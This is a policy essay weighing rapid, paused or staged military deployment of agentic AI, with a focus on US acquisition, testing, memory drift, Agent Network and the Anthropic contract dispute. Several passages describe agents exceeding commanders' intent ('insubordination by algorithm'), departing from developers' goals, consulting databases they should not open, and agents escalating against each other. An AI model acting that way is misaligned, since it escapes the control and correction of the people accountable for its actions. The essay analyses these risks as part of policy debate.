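# Pausing or staging the military deployment of agentic AI: the arguments, the evidence and the options in acquisition and testing

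## What agentic AI is and how armed forces buy and test it

Agentic AI is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions, tools and sources. Such a system is called an AI agent. Armed forces have begun using agents to draft campaign plans, search intelligence for possible targets and run parts of cyber operations. The fullest public record comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) uses agents in regional headquarters and on ordinary office computers. Officials, researchers and contractors disagree about how fast armed forces should adopt agents. Much of the disagreement is about how agents differ from earlier military software and how militaries buy and test software.

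### From classifier to agent

Much of the military's earlier AI consisted of classifiers. A classifier takes in one type of data, such as a frame of drone video, and returns one type of answer, such as a box around each truck. Engineers set both types before anyone uses it. A chatbot built on a large language model, which produces text from patterns in a large body of writing, accepts almost any question and returns almost any text, then leaves the next step to a person. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) likens such models to clever junior staffers who can summarise and draft but cannot carry out a complex task. Tadross and Jonker work for Scale AI, which sells agents to the Pentagon, so the comparison partly serves to promote its products, though the distinction is real enough.

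An AI agent takes the next step in a task itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sketches a planning assistant of this kind. Given a campaign objective by a headquarters, the assistant queries databases on the weather, the enemy and friendly units, then divides the work among sub-agents: one models supply, another models strikes, and another works out what intelligence to collect. An orchestrator (the control loop that hands out tasks and gathers results) merges their output into "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans. Because the assistant stores its planning history, the options from earlier sessions shape the ones it offers later. When the enemy moves or the forecast changes, it reorders its priorities and revises the plans without being asked.

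The planning assistant chose which databases to consult without instructions from the staff. That matters for command and control, the exercise of authority over forces by setting intent and then directing and adjusting operations. Richard and colleagues borrow a scheme that describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. The planning assistant shifts all three, often without an officer ordering a reorganisation. It shapes what the commander knows by selecting sources, and it merges the sub-agents' reports, which staff officers used to do by talking to each other. Its behaviour also varies more than a classifier's, since each step feeds the next and a small early difference can grow. Two staffs could give it the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake.

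It helps to distinguish three terms. The *model* is the trained network that interprets, reasons and selects actions; Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT both run on such models. The *agent* is the model plus its memory, tools and control loop. The *deployed system* is one or more agents together with their data, their operators and the organisation around them. A public benchmark score measures the model and gives a commander rather little information about the deployed system, because the same model could be part of an assistant that only reads weather reports or one that can send tasking orders to a drone squadron.

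### Advice and weapons

The planning assistant is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. By contrast, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also describes human-supervised weapons, whose engagements an operator can watch and halt, and semi-autonomous weapons, such as fire-and-forget missiles, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

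The directive's requirements include testing in realistic conditions, retesting after changes, and senior approval before development and again before fielding. But it does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The planning assistant produces maps and text, so none of these requirements apply to it, even if its strike options determine which building a missile hits.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes this boundary. In it, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and times strikes can "select and engage" in exactly the directive's sense, so the definition should cover it. They also want the United States to build such software faster. Their proposal gives two different scopes, however. One sentence would cover any agent *capable*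 of selecting and engaging without further human intervention, which excludes the planning assistant. Another would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which includes the planning assistant and a good deal of logistics software.

Official policy is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, whereas today a person initiates them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September. No revised text had appeared publicly by early December.

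### GenAI.mil, Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists GenAI.mil and Agent Network among seven "pace-setting projects" meant to speed up the use of AI. Thunderforge is older and comes from a different office.

GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini was available first, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The portal does not include Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while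 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August. More than 2 million people used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Most of that is chat, but the portal also offers Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build agents by describing them in plain language. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* gives action-item summaries and award submissions as typical jobs. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000 in early July. By November Google was claiming over half a million in Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored. Many of these agents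 are probably little more than saved instructions for a recurring form, but someone still has to know what they do. One Pentagon intelligence security official said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

Thunderforge is the closest real system to the planning assistant. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for a prototype. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it combines Scale AI's agent applications, the Lattice software of the defence firm Anduril, and a Microsoft language model. Under the plans in the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, agents would simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, at first for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.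 Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command was about to use the prototype in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, only three months after the contract.

Agent Network is closer to combat. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It builds on software from Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already handles much of the military's targeting analysis, and from Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents. Officials told MeriTalk that the first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", on a common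 network instead of separate tools for each unit. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) had defined the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The launch announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This limit covers only the final choice of target and the strike itself. An agent that gives a commander a handful of options has already left out everything else it scanned. The announcement also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but it does not specify any tests, pass marks or dates, or who will do the testing.

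### The ordinary path

Suppose an army wants the truck-finding classifier. Someone first writes a *requirement* that states which vehicles it must find, from what height, in what weather and with how many misses. A buying office turns the requirement into a *contract*. For new technology, this is often a prototype agreement with lighter rules, which the Defense Innovation Unit specialises in. The vendor then builds a *prototype*. In *developmental testing*, engineers from the vendor and the programme office measure the prototype against the specification and fix what fails. In *operational testing*, typical users try it under realistic conditions, with tired soldiers, poor radio links and an opposing force that hides its trucks, so that testers can find out whether the unit does its job better with the software than without it.

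The classifier also needs an *authorization to operate*, a formal decision by a responsible official that it may run on a military network at an accepted level of risk. *Fielding* follows, with training and manuals, and then *updates*, each of which should be retested as thoroughly as the change warrants. The order varies in practice. For example, software may need a provisional authorization before anyone can test it on a live network. Authorization is also a well-known bottleneck. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* that it can take up to two years, and Stanley's office is trying out agents that do the paperwork.

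Test results are one factor in the decision to field a system. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. They separate both from the fielding decision, which weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Usually someone outside the test organisation makes the decision, and a commander may reasonably accept a mediocre system when the alternative is worse. Testers can best present their contribution as an assurance case, which sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. For the classifier, the argument is that the test videos resembled the real ones and that the fielded software is the same software engineers tested.

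### Where an agent leaves the path

Both halves of that argument are hard to make for the planning assistant, starting with the requirement. "Produce sound courses of action" is hard to turn into a specification, because several different plans may be sound and a bad one may look fine on paper. Many agents have no formal requirement at all. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a Pentagon team built an agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and cut the time for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Requirement, prototype and first use all happened more or less in that tent. This is an appealing way to make software, but it leaves no obvious role for an independent tester.

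The contract also changes because the Pentagon is renting the most important component, the model, from a commercial developer that trains it for the whole market and replaces it on its own timetable. NSPM-11 therefore requires contract clauses, or some other means, to prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also calls for testing and evaluation, and for the most advanced models to reach users "without delay". Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper for programme managers, notes that the January strategy includes a 30-day requirement for "AI Model Parity" with the commercial state of the art. Authorization can take two years, so some part of the ordinary process has to be shortened to meet that requirement.

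Stanley's approach cuts some of the work done before fielding. Stanley described the aim as getting a product to 80%, testing it thoroughly, finding what is broken and fixing it. This is hard to object to for a tool that drafts travel forms, but for one that proposes strikes, it means that part of the operational testing happens during real operations.

Testers who do get access to an agent find it harder to test than a classifier, because they don't choose all of its inputs. The planning assistant fetches many of its own while it runs, so two trials of the same scenario may involve different information. Testers need to examine the trajectory (the whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and actions in one run) as well as the final plan, because an agent can reach a decent plan by using a database it should not have opened.

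Authorization to operate mostly concerns security, so it does not fill the gap. Impact Level 5 authorization allows a model to handle sensitive unclassified files but does not establish whether its plans are good. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a September 2026 instruction requires military software teams to log the models and versions they use to write or test code. These logs would make a change of model traceable, but the rule is about software development rather than the use of agents to advise a command post.

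The ordinary process for buying and testing fits agentic AI worst when it comes to updates. Retesting normally begins when someone declares a change, such as a new version or a new sensor. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group from one watch to the next. It gives the incoming officer its observations and its own earlier inferences without marking which are which. Over the weeks, its stored material changes its behaviour. The version number stays the same, so nothing triggers a new test, and the old results become outdated while the records show an unchanged system. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid but remove the reason for having the agent. An unintended change in an agent's behaviour during service, with or without a software update, is called drift.

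Richard and colleagues based this account of the mismatch on 240 testing practices drawn from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They reasoned about where agents would cause problems for those practices but ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already handle some of these problems. Their reasoning about memory still seems hard to refute, because a rule that applies only when a change is declared will miss undeclared changes.

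### Pause, staged release and gate

A *pause* is a halt to the fielding or use of a defined class of systems until a set date or until a condition is met. For example, a command could bar agents with long-term memory from targeting work until operational test results are available, while still allowing agents that fill in travel forms.

*Staged release* means fielding a system in steps and widening its users, tasks or autonomy only when evidence specified in advance is in, rather than on a timetable. The planning assistant might begin in an exercise, move to one headquarters where it can read databases but change nothing, and only later gain the power to task other systems. Between the steps are *gates*, decision points with written conditions for going on, holding or going back. Conditional approvals already exist for other equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS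 Employment* describes an order on counter-drone systems under which officials issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Those approvals are meant to speed up fielding, so staging can hasten a system's deployment as well as delay it.

Advocates of rapid deployment want to give units agents now and fix problems as they arise, because they expect to learn more from service than from a test range and fear that rivals will not wait. Advocates of a pause want to keep some or all military agents out of service until there is good evidence of how they will behave in use. Advocates of staged release want to start now with narrow tasks that people can check and undo, and to widen use only after seeing the results of the previous stage.

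## The case for deploying quickly

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, set out the official case for rapid deployment on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memo, the Department of War's AI Acceleration Strategy. In June President Trump extended much of it to the intelligence agencies with the national security memorandum NSPM-11. Former officials, serving officers, think-tank authors and companies have made versions of the same case, some of them before the administration did.

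### The January strategy

Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". Commercial developers set the pace, so in his view the military that adopts their products first will have the advantage. He believes the United States starts with advantages in computing power, private capital and two decades of combat data, but that its own procedures are slowing it down. The memo therefore says officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war" and orders them to remove "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and authorizations to operate, with a new board to waive requirements that no statute imposes.

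Seven pace-setting projects are meant to show everyone else how to deploy AI quickly. For warfighting, Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, Agent Network builds agents for battle management, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. For intelligence, Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years. Project Grant is meant to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a very vague description. The other two are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, the latter a playbook for building agents that do administrative work.

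Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month and had six months, until 9 July, to have the system's intended users give a first demonstration of it. Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to measure how quickly the projects deploy, how much people use the results and what difference they make to missions. The public memo contains no instruction to count errors, which is odd because the strategy relies on failure to speed up learning.

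Its most concrete demand is for a delivery schedule that enables the newest commercial models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Because the order requires only that deployment be possible, a unit could presumably stay on an older model, but vendors have less flexibility. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, says the rule may tilt contract awards towards companies that update often.

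### NSPM-11 and the missing office

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, every AI system that the agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This means it should do its job, keep doing it outside the conditions its designers expected, pursue the goals people give it, and remain open to monitoring and correction. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use these systems.

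The duty of assurance falls on "the national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum does not name a responsible office or direct any money to the work. But they also call the removal of many old barriers long overdue.

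Their objection needs qualifying, because a later part of the memorandum assigns the job of writing test methods. The Secretary of War, working through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods within 120 days, by early October. They and the head of the NSA must also write a joint assurance strategy by then. But the text does not require any office to apply the methods to a particular agent before a command uses it. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month limit for new models to NSPM-11, but the 30-day limit comes from Hegseth and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

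Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, view the memorandum more favorably in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and that agencies can adopt AI quickly because they have built the means to trust it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum that Trump replaced, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. Nguyen's reading is the most defensible version of the case for speed, but it depends on test methods being developed about as fast as the models.

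### Faster decisions win

The first argument is that agents would give commanders a combat advantage by speeding up planning. According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), American planners can take two years to write a plan for a whole theatre of war, and small adjustments can take months. The finished plan then goes out of date as the enemy buys new drones. If agents could revise and simulate plans continuously, the paper argues, commanders would have options that fit the present situation. It compares this to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. Scale AI would profit if the Pentagon followed the paper's recommendation to turn prototypes, such as the company's own Thunderforge, into fully funded programmes.

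In the CSIS report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer make a similar case about headquarters. They argue that a staff system inherited from Napoleon is too slow, and that smaller staffs with AI support could cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes. They also want officers who can check the AI's recommendations and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office supported the report and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, so the report adds less independent support than one from a different publisher normally would.

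Officials and officers also hold this view. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has told the department to match the pace of private AI companies to keep "decision superiority", according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. Scale AI quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that every part of the force must use advanced technology to improve command and decision-making.

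The argument is most convincing where people cannot keep up. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll's example, also in Scale AI's paper, is a swarm of 1,000 drones. But systems such as Patriot and Aegis already engage incoming missiles at machine speed without agents built on language models. The gain is less certain for campaign planning. Even if a plan takes minutes to write, ships still take weeks to cross the Pacific, and the chess comparison holds only if the extra moves are good ones.

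### Only real use reveals real faults

Hegseth's strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get the software, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Staffs use tools in ways that testers did not imagine, on data messier than the test sets, and an enemy will try tricks that test ranges have not reproduced.

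*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) describes a programme to modernise military operations centres. Its developers worked directly with the people who would use the tools. The programme went from widespread criticism to a minimum working capability in 18 months, and to global deployment six months later. Radha Plumb used to run the Pentagon's AI office, which led the programme, so the paper is partly an account of her former office's success.

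A smaller example from Scale AI's paper shows better how the learning happens. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center added automatic intruder detection to security cameras. In bright daylight and full darkness the software matched or beat human guards. At dawn and dusk it was nearly useless, because it received less data from the cameras. The centre wrote operating instructions that allowed half the usual guards by day and night, but called for full staffing at dawn and dusk and even for switching the software off at those times. The centre found this easily remedied fault because it ran the software on existing camera feeds and compared it with guards under different conditions before telling anyone to reduce staffing.

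Scale AI wants the Pentagon to learn about agents by "diving straight into their use" in large wargames and in the training of planning staffs. It also suggests pitting staffs with agents against staffs without them to measure any advantage. Most critics of rapid deployment could accept this kind of learning, because an agent's failure in a wargame doesn't kill anyone.

### Inaction carries risk too

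Without agents, military staffs will keep working as they do now, with tired officers missing warnings and plans going out of date. Trump also states in NSPM-11 that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. If that is right, delay means some civilians will suffer avoidable harm, although nobody will ever identify them. An agent should therefore be compared with the staff it would assist, which may be far from perfect.

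Hegseth makes the strongest version of this argument, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what the people in charge of it intend. MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers* reports that in September Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the department's traditional way of doing things "the most risky course of action". Plumb and Horowitz advise the Pentagon to "push the go button" for a more ordinary reason. Its workforce is shrinking, so it could end up with too few people to work in the old way and without the tools to work in a new one.

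These arguments show that delay carries risks, but not that those risks are larger than the risks of deploying too early. Which is larger depends on the task, yet Hegseth says delay is the larger risk for every project and gives no estimate for any of them. He is surely right about an agent that summarises meetings. But if an agent proposes targets, an official would want to know how often staffs make serious errors with it and without it, which Scale AI's paired wargames could begin to measure. Stanley's own speech is a little awkward here, because Stanley warned allies not to repeat American mistakes in adopting AI that had "wasted a lot of time and money", and those were losses the Pentagon could recover from.

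### Slow procurement delivers obsolete models

The fourth argument is that slow authorization leaves the military with outdated models. If authorization takes the full two years, a model that was new when the paperwork began will be several generations old when a soldier first uses it. Staff may then have worse tools at work than on their own phones. Hegseth writes that the department cannot rely on models that are "months or years old". Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to close the gap between what the public can use and what the national security workforce can use.

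Some officers are already working to shorter timetables. Edwards (2026) reports in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* that Kinney's Defense Intelligence Agency launched a 90-day sprint to build an agency-wide AI platform. Mike Groen, a former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the day to celebrate will be when "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

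Supporters of rapid deployment disagree about where the Pentagon's AI office should sit. When the Pentagon moved the office under its research chief in August 2025, Plumb and Horowitz warned that the change would add bureaucracy and signal that AI was still an experiment. Andrew Mapes, now the office's second-in-command, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has let it work much more quickly.

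Of the four arguments, this is probably the hardest to dispute, since few people would defend two years of paperwork as a way to make software safe. The difficulty is deciding what should replace it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that squeezing evaluation into 30 days is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. Replacing models frequently also makes it harder to learn from using them. What a unit learns about bad data or confusing screens will still apply after a change of model, but what it learns about a particular model's errors, such as which kinds of report it tends to misread, may not.

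### Where learning in use works

An error that an agent makes in service can improve it only if someone notices the error, undoes or at least survives it, and reports it to people who can fix the software. Contract drafting meets these conditions fairly well. It is one of Plumb and Horowitz's examples, and they say AI can produce in hours a contract that now takes weeks.

Suppose an agent drafts a truck maintenance contract and gets a delivery date wrong. The contracting officer reads the draft, and so does the company, which will complain if it cannot meet the date. Correcting the date takes minutes before signature, and the parties can amend the contract afterwards. The office can also log the agent's errors with little extra work by comparing its drafts with the signed contracts. After a few hundred contracts, the developers would know a lot about where the agent goes wrong. Some mistakes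 would still be missed, because the company will not complain about an inconspicuous clause that favours it. But for work like this, deploying an agent early and correcting it often is better than waiting a long time for one that makes no mistakes.

In a hypothetical case, a commander uses an agent that offers target options, as Agent Network does. A building that used to be a command post is now a clinic. An old database still lists the command post, while a recent report mentions the clinic under a slightly different place name. The agent fails to connect the two records and offers the building as one of three options, with exact coordinates and a clear rationale. The commander approves it.

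Nobody can undo the strike. The commander saw three tidy options and had no particular reason to look for the missing report. The damage assessment may record a direct hit on the intended building, so the files will show the error as a success. People will discover it only if someone outside the process investigates, or if the unit kept the agent's whole trajectory and an analyst reads it. The opposite mistake, in which the agent drops a real threat from its list, is even harder to find because the commander never learns there was a decision to make.

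If each error is equally likely to be noticed and reported, the first report comes, on average, at the second error when staff report half of an agent's errors, and at the hundredth when they report one in a hundred. Using the agent more heavily makes the first report come sooner, but doesn't reduce the average number of errors that come before it.

A high tempo also makes people less likely to notice errors. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's campaign against Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each target against the original sources, checking them all would take more than 40 analysts on 12-hour shifts. A command could assign that many, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

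In its paper, Scale AI similarly would allow a high degree of autonomy where effects are time-critical, tightly bounded or largely reversible, but expects that strikes on individuals and operations in cities will need a direct human decision, even if that slows them somewhat. The visibility of faults deserves as much weight as Scale AI gives reversibility, because a person who makes the final decision can still be choosing from a list with a hidden fault in it.

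### The July deadline

Hegseth's projects were supposed to supply evidence for the strategy by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its deadline for the first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status. They don't say which projects they mean, and their claim that the department had said nothing is too sweeping, because GenAI.mil was already in wide use by then and the Pentagon had launched Agent Network two weeks before the deadline. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that Stanley called Agent Network "warfighting AI at operational scale", although its promised testing was still to come.

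Swarm Forge also had a trial scheduled. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that 25 companies, chosen from a record 133 submissions, would take part in an event in Florida from 22 to 26 June, some only as observers. So there was activity before the deadline, possibly including private demonstrations. But outsiders can't learn from a launch or a list of participants whether a system worked, or what its users learned when it didn't.

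Most news since then has been about the office in charge. In November the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes will continue, and quotes Stanley as saying that the office has "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Before the change, the CDAO website described all seven projects and named nine officials, but gave no dates or results.

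Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found on 24 November that the office's new site no longer gave basic details of its priorities and structure and named only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director of the Maven programme had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who runs Maven now.

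## The case for a pause, and what a pause could cover

The Pentagon launched Agent Network with three regional commands before it had published any test results. People who want to hold back some military agents object that an armed force should know how an agent fails before commanders depend on it, at least where a failure could kill someone or start a war.

### Who asks for what

Few people call for a halt to all military agents. Most public demands concern particular uses, and some of them are older than agents.

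In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) come close to rejecting agents in command posts. Both work at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, but give only their own views. They call the commercial idea of "autonomous agents as primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command and control. They do, however, ask for software that supports officers' judgement without replacing it. That would rule out an agent that sends orders to units by itself but allow the planning assistant, provided that officers really do judge its plans.

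Humanitarian and human rights bodies have concentrated on weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to keep the use of force under meaningful human control, which governments have discussed at the UN for years. Such a treaty would probably not cover Agent Network, because a commander still chooses the targets. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a narrower bill in 2023 that would bar federal spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

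Former officers appear in the public record mainly as supporters of Anthropic, the AI company that sued the Pentagon this year, and supporting its lawsuit is not the same as asking for a pause. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for the company from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

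Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for two purposes, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it was willing to sell its models for much other military work. Its terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

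*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for such narrow demands. It argues that critics should name the military system they mean, because a fault in one type of system is often weak evidence about another. For example, an error by an agent that proposes targets is little reason to switch off an agent that fills in travel forms.

### Why hold an agent back

Annett and Giordano worry most about behaviour that nobody programmed or anticipated. Such behaviour can go beyond what the commander intended, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". An officer who delegates a task still answers for the result, and so needs a fair idea of what the subordinate will do. In the Anthropic case, neither side disputed that language models can depart from their developers' goals, or that the risk rises when they act with little supervision.

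None of this shows how often agents fail, and officers fail unexpectedly too. But armies have long experience of how officers go wrong. A tired officer also usually misleads only one headquarters, while a fault in a model can appear on the same day in every headquarters that uses it.

Some failures are also permanent. A command can wait three months for better evidence about an agent that proposes targets and still deploy it afterwards, but if it deploys the agent now and strikes the clinic in the earlier example, it cannot undo the harm. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because staff without the agent may miss an attack that it would have spotted. The argument for a pause is therefore strongest for strikes that a command can postpone, and weaker for warning and defence.

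A third worry is that agents could act faster than political leaders can control them. Annett and Giordano point out that commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down. Software built for speed may fall into cycles of action and reaction, especially if the other side has agents too. For example, one navy's agent might recommend moving two destroyers closer to a strait for better radar coverage. The other navy's agent might treat this as preparation for an attack and recommend dispersing missile launchers, which the first agent would then report as a threat. Officers on both sides could approve several sensible-looking steps before either government had discussed the first one. This mechanism is plausible, but Annett and Giordano offer no case in which it has happened.

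The best-supported argument for a pause is that militaries come to depend on agents. Once a staff has reorganised its work around an agent, a commander who withdraws it also loses the work it was doing. Withdrawal gets harder every month, so a commander who finds a serious fault may decide to live with it. This answers advocates of rapid deployment, who expect to fix faults after fielding, because sometimes the only fix is to remove the agent. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to remove a single company's models.

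### What a pause would stop

A proposal for a pause has to state its scope, its length and the condition for restarting. The effect on Agent Network would depend heavily on the scope.

| Scope of the pause | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | Agent Network at all three commands, plus the agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil | Chatbots, classifiers and ordinary software |
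| Target recommendation | Agents that find, rank or propose targets | Agents that plan supply or model the weather |
| Nuclear command | Probably nothing, since the Pentagon has announced no nuclear role for Agent Network | Everything it does now |
| One model | Every agent that runs on that model, until engineers substitute another | Agents that run on other models |
| One command | All use at Southern Command, for example | Use at the Pacific and European commands |

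A pause on target recommendation fits the arguments best, but it is hard to define. Suppose a command switches off its targeting agents but keeps an agent that summarises activity around a port. The summary mentions three buildings with unusual traffic, and a targeting officer copies them into a list. Software is still helping to choose targets, even though the targeting program is paused. To work, the rule would have to cover what any software may show a targeting officer.

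A pause on nuclear uses of agentic AI would require militaries to give up little and would attract wide support, but it would leave a similar gap if it covered only the launch decision. An agent could still write the summary of missile movements that reaches the president's advisers.

A pause on one model has a clear scope and makes sense when the model is at fault. In the clinic example, the cause was an old database and two slightly different place names, so a new model might well make the same mistake. Pausing at one command looks arbitrary, since the same agent would be treated as too risky in Miami and acceptable in Hawaii. But it would let analysts compare staffs with and without agents during real work, though only roughly, because the commands face very different problems.

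A pause can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date lets a headquarters plan, but it may arrive before anyone has done the tests. A condition ties the restart to evidence, but it may go unmet if nobody works on it. A sensible pause would probably have both a written condition and a date by which a named official must publish the results and decide whether to end the pause.

### The Anthropic dispute

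US agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what military users asked the model. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger, and its security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work while they applied.

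In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He said that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance was mostly a legal problem, because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law did not foresee.

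That difference matters for designing a pause, because better test results could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but a better model would do little to answer the objection to surveillance. Answering that objection would require new law.

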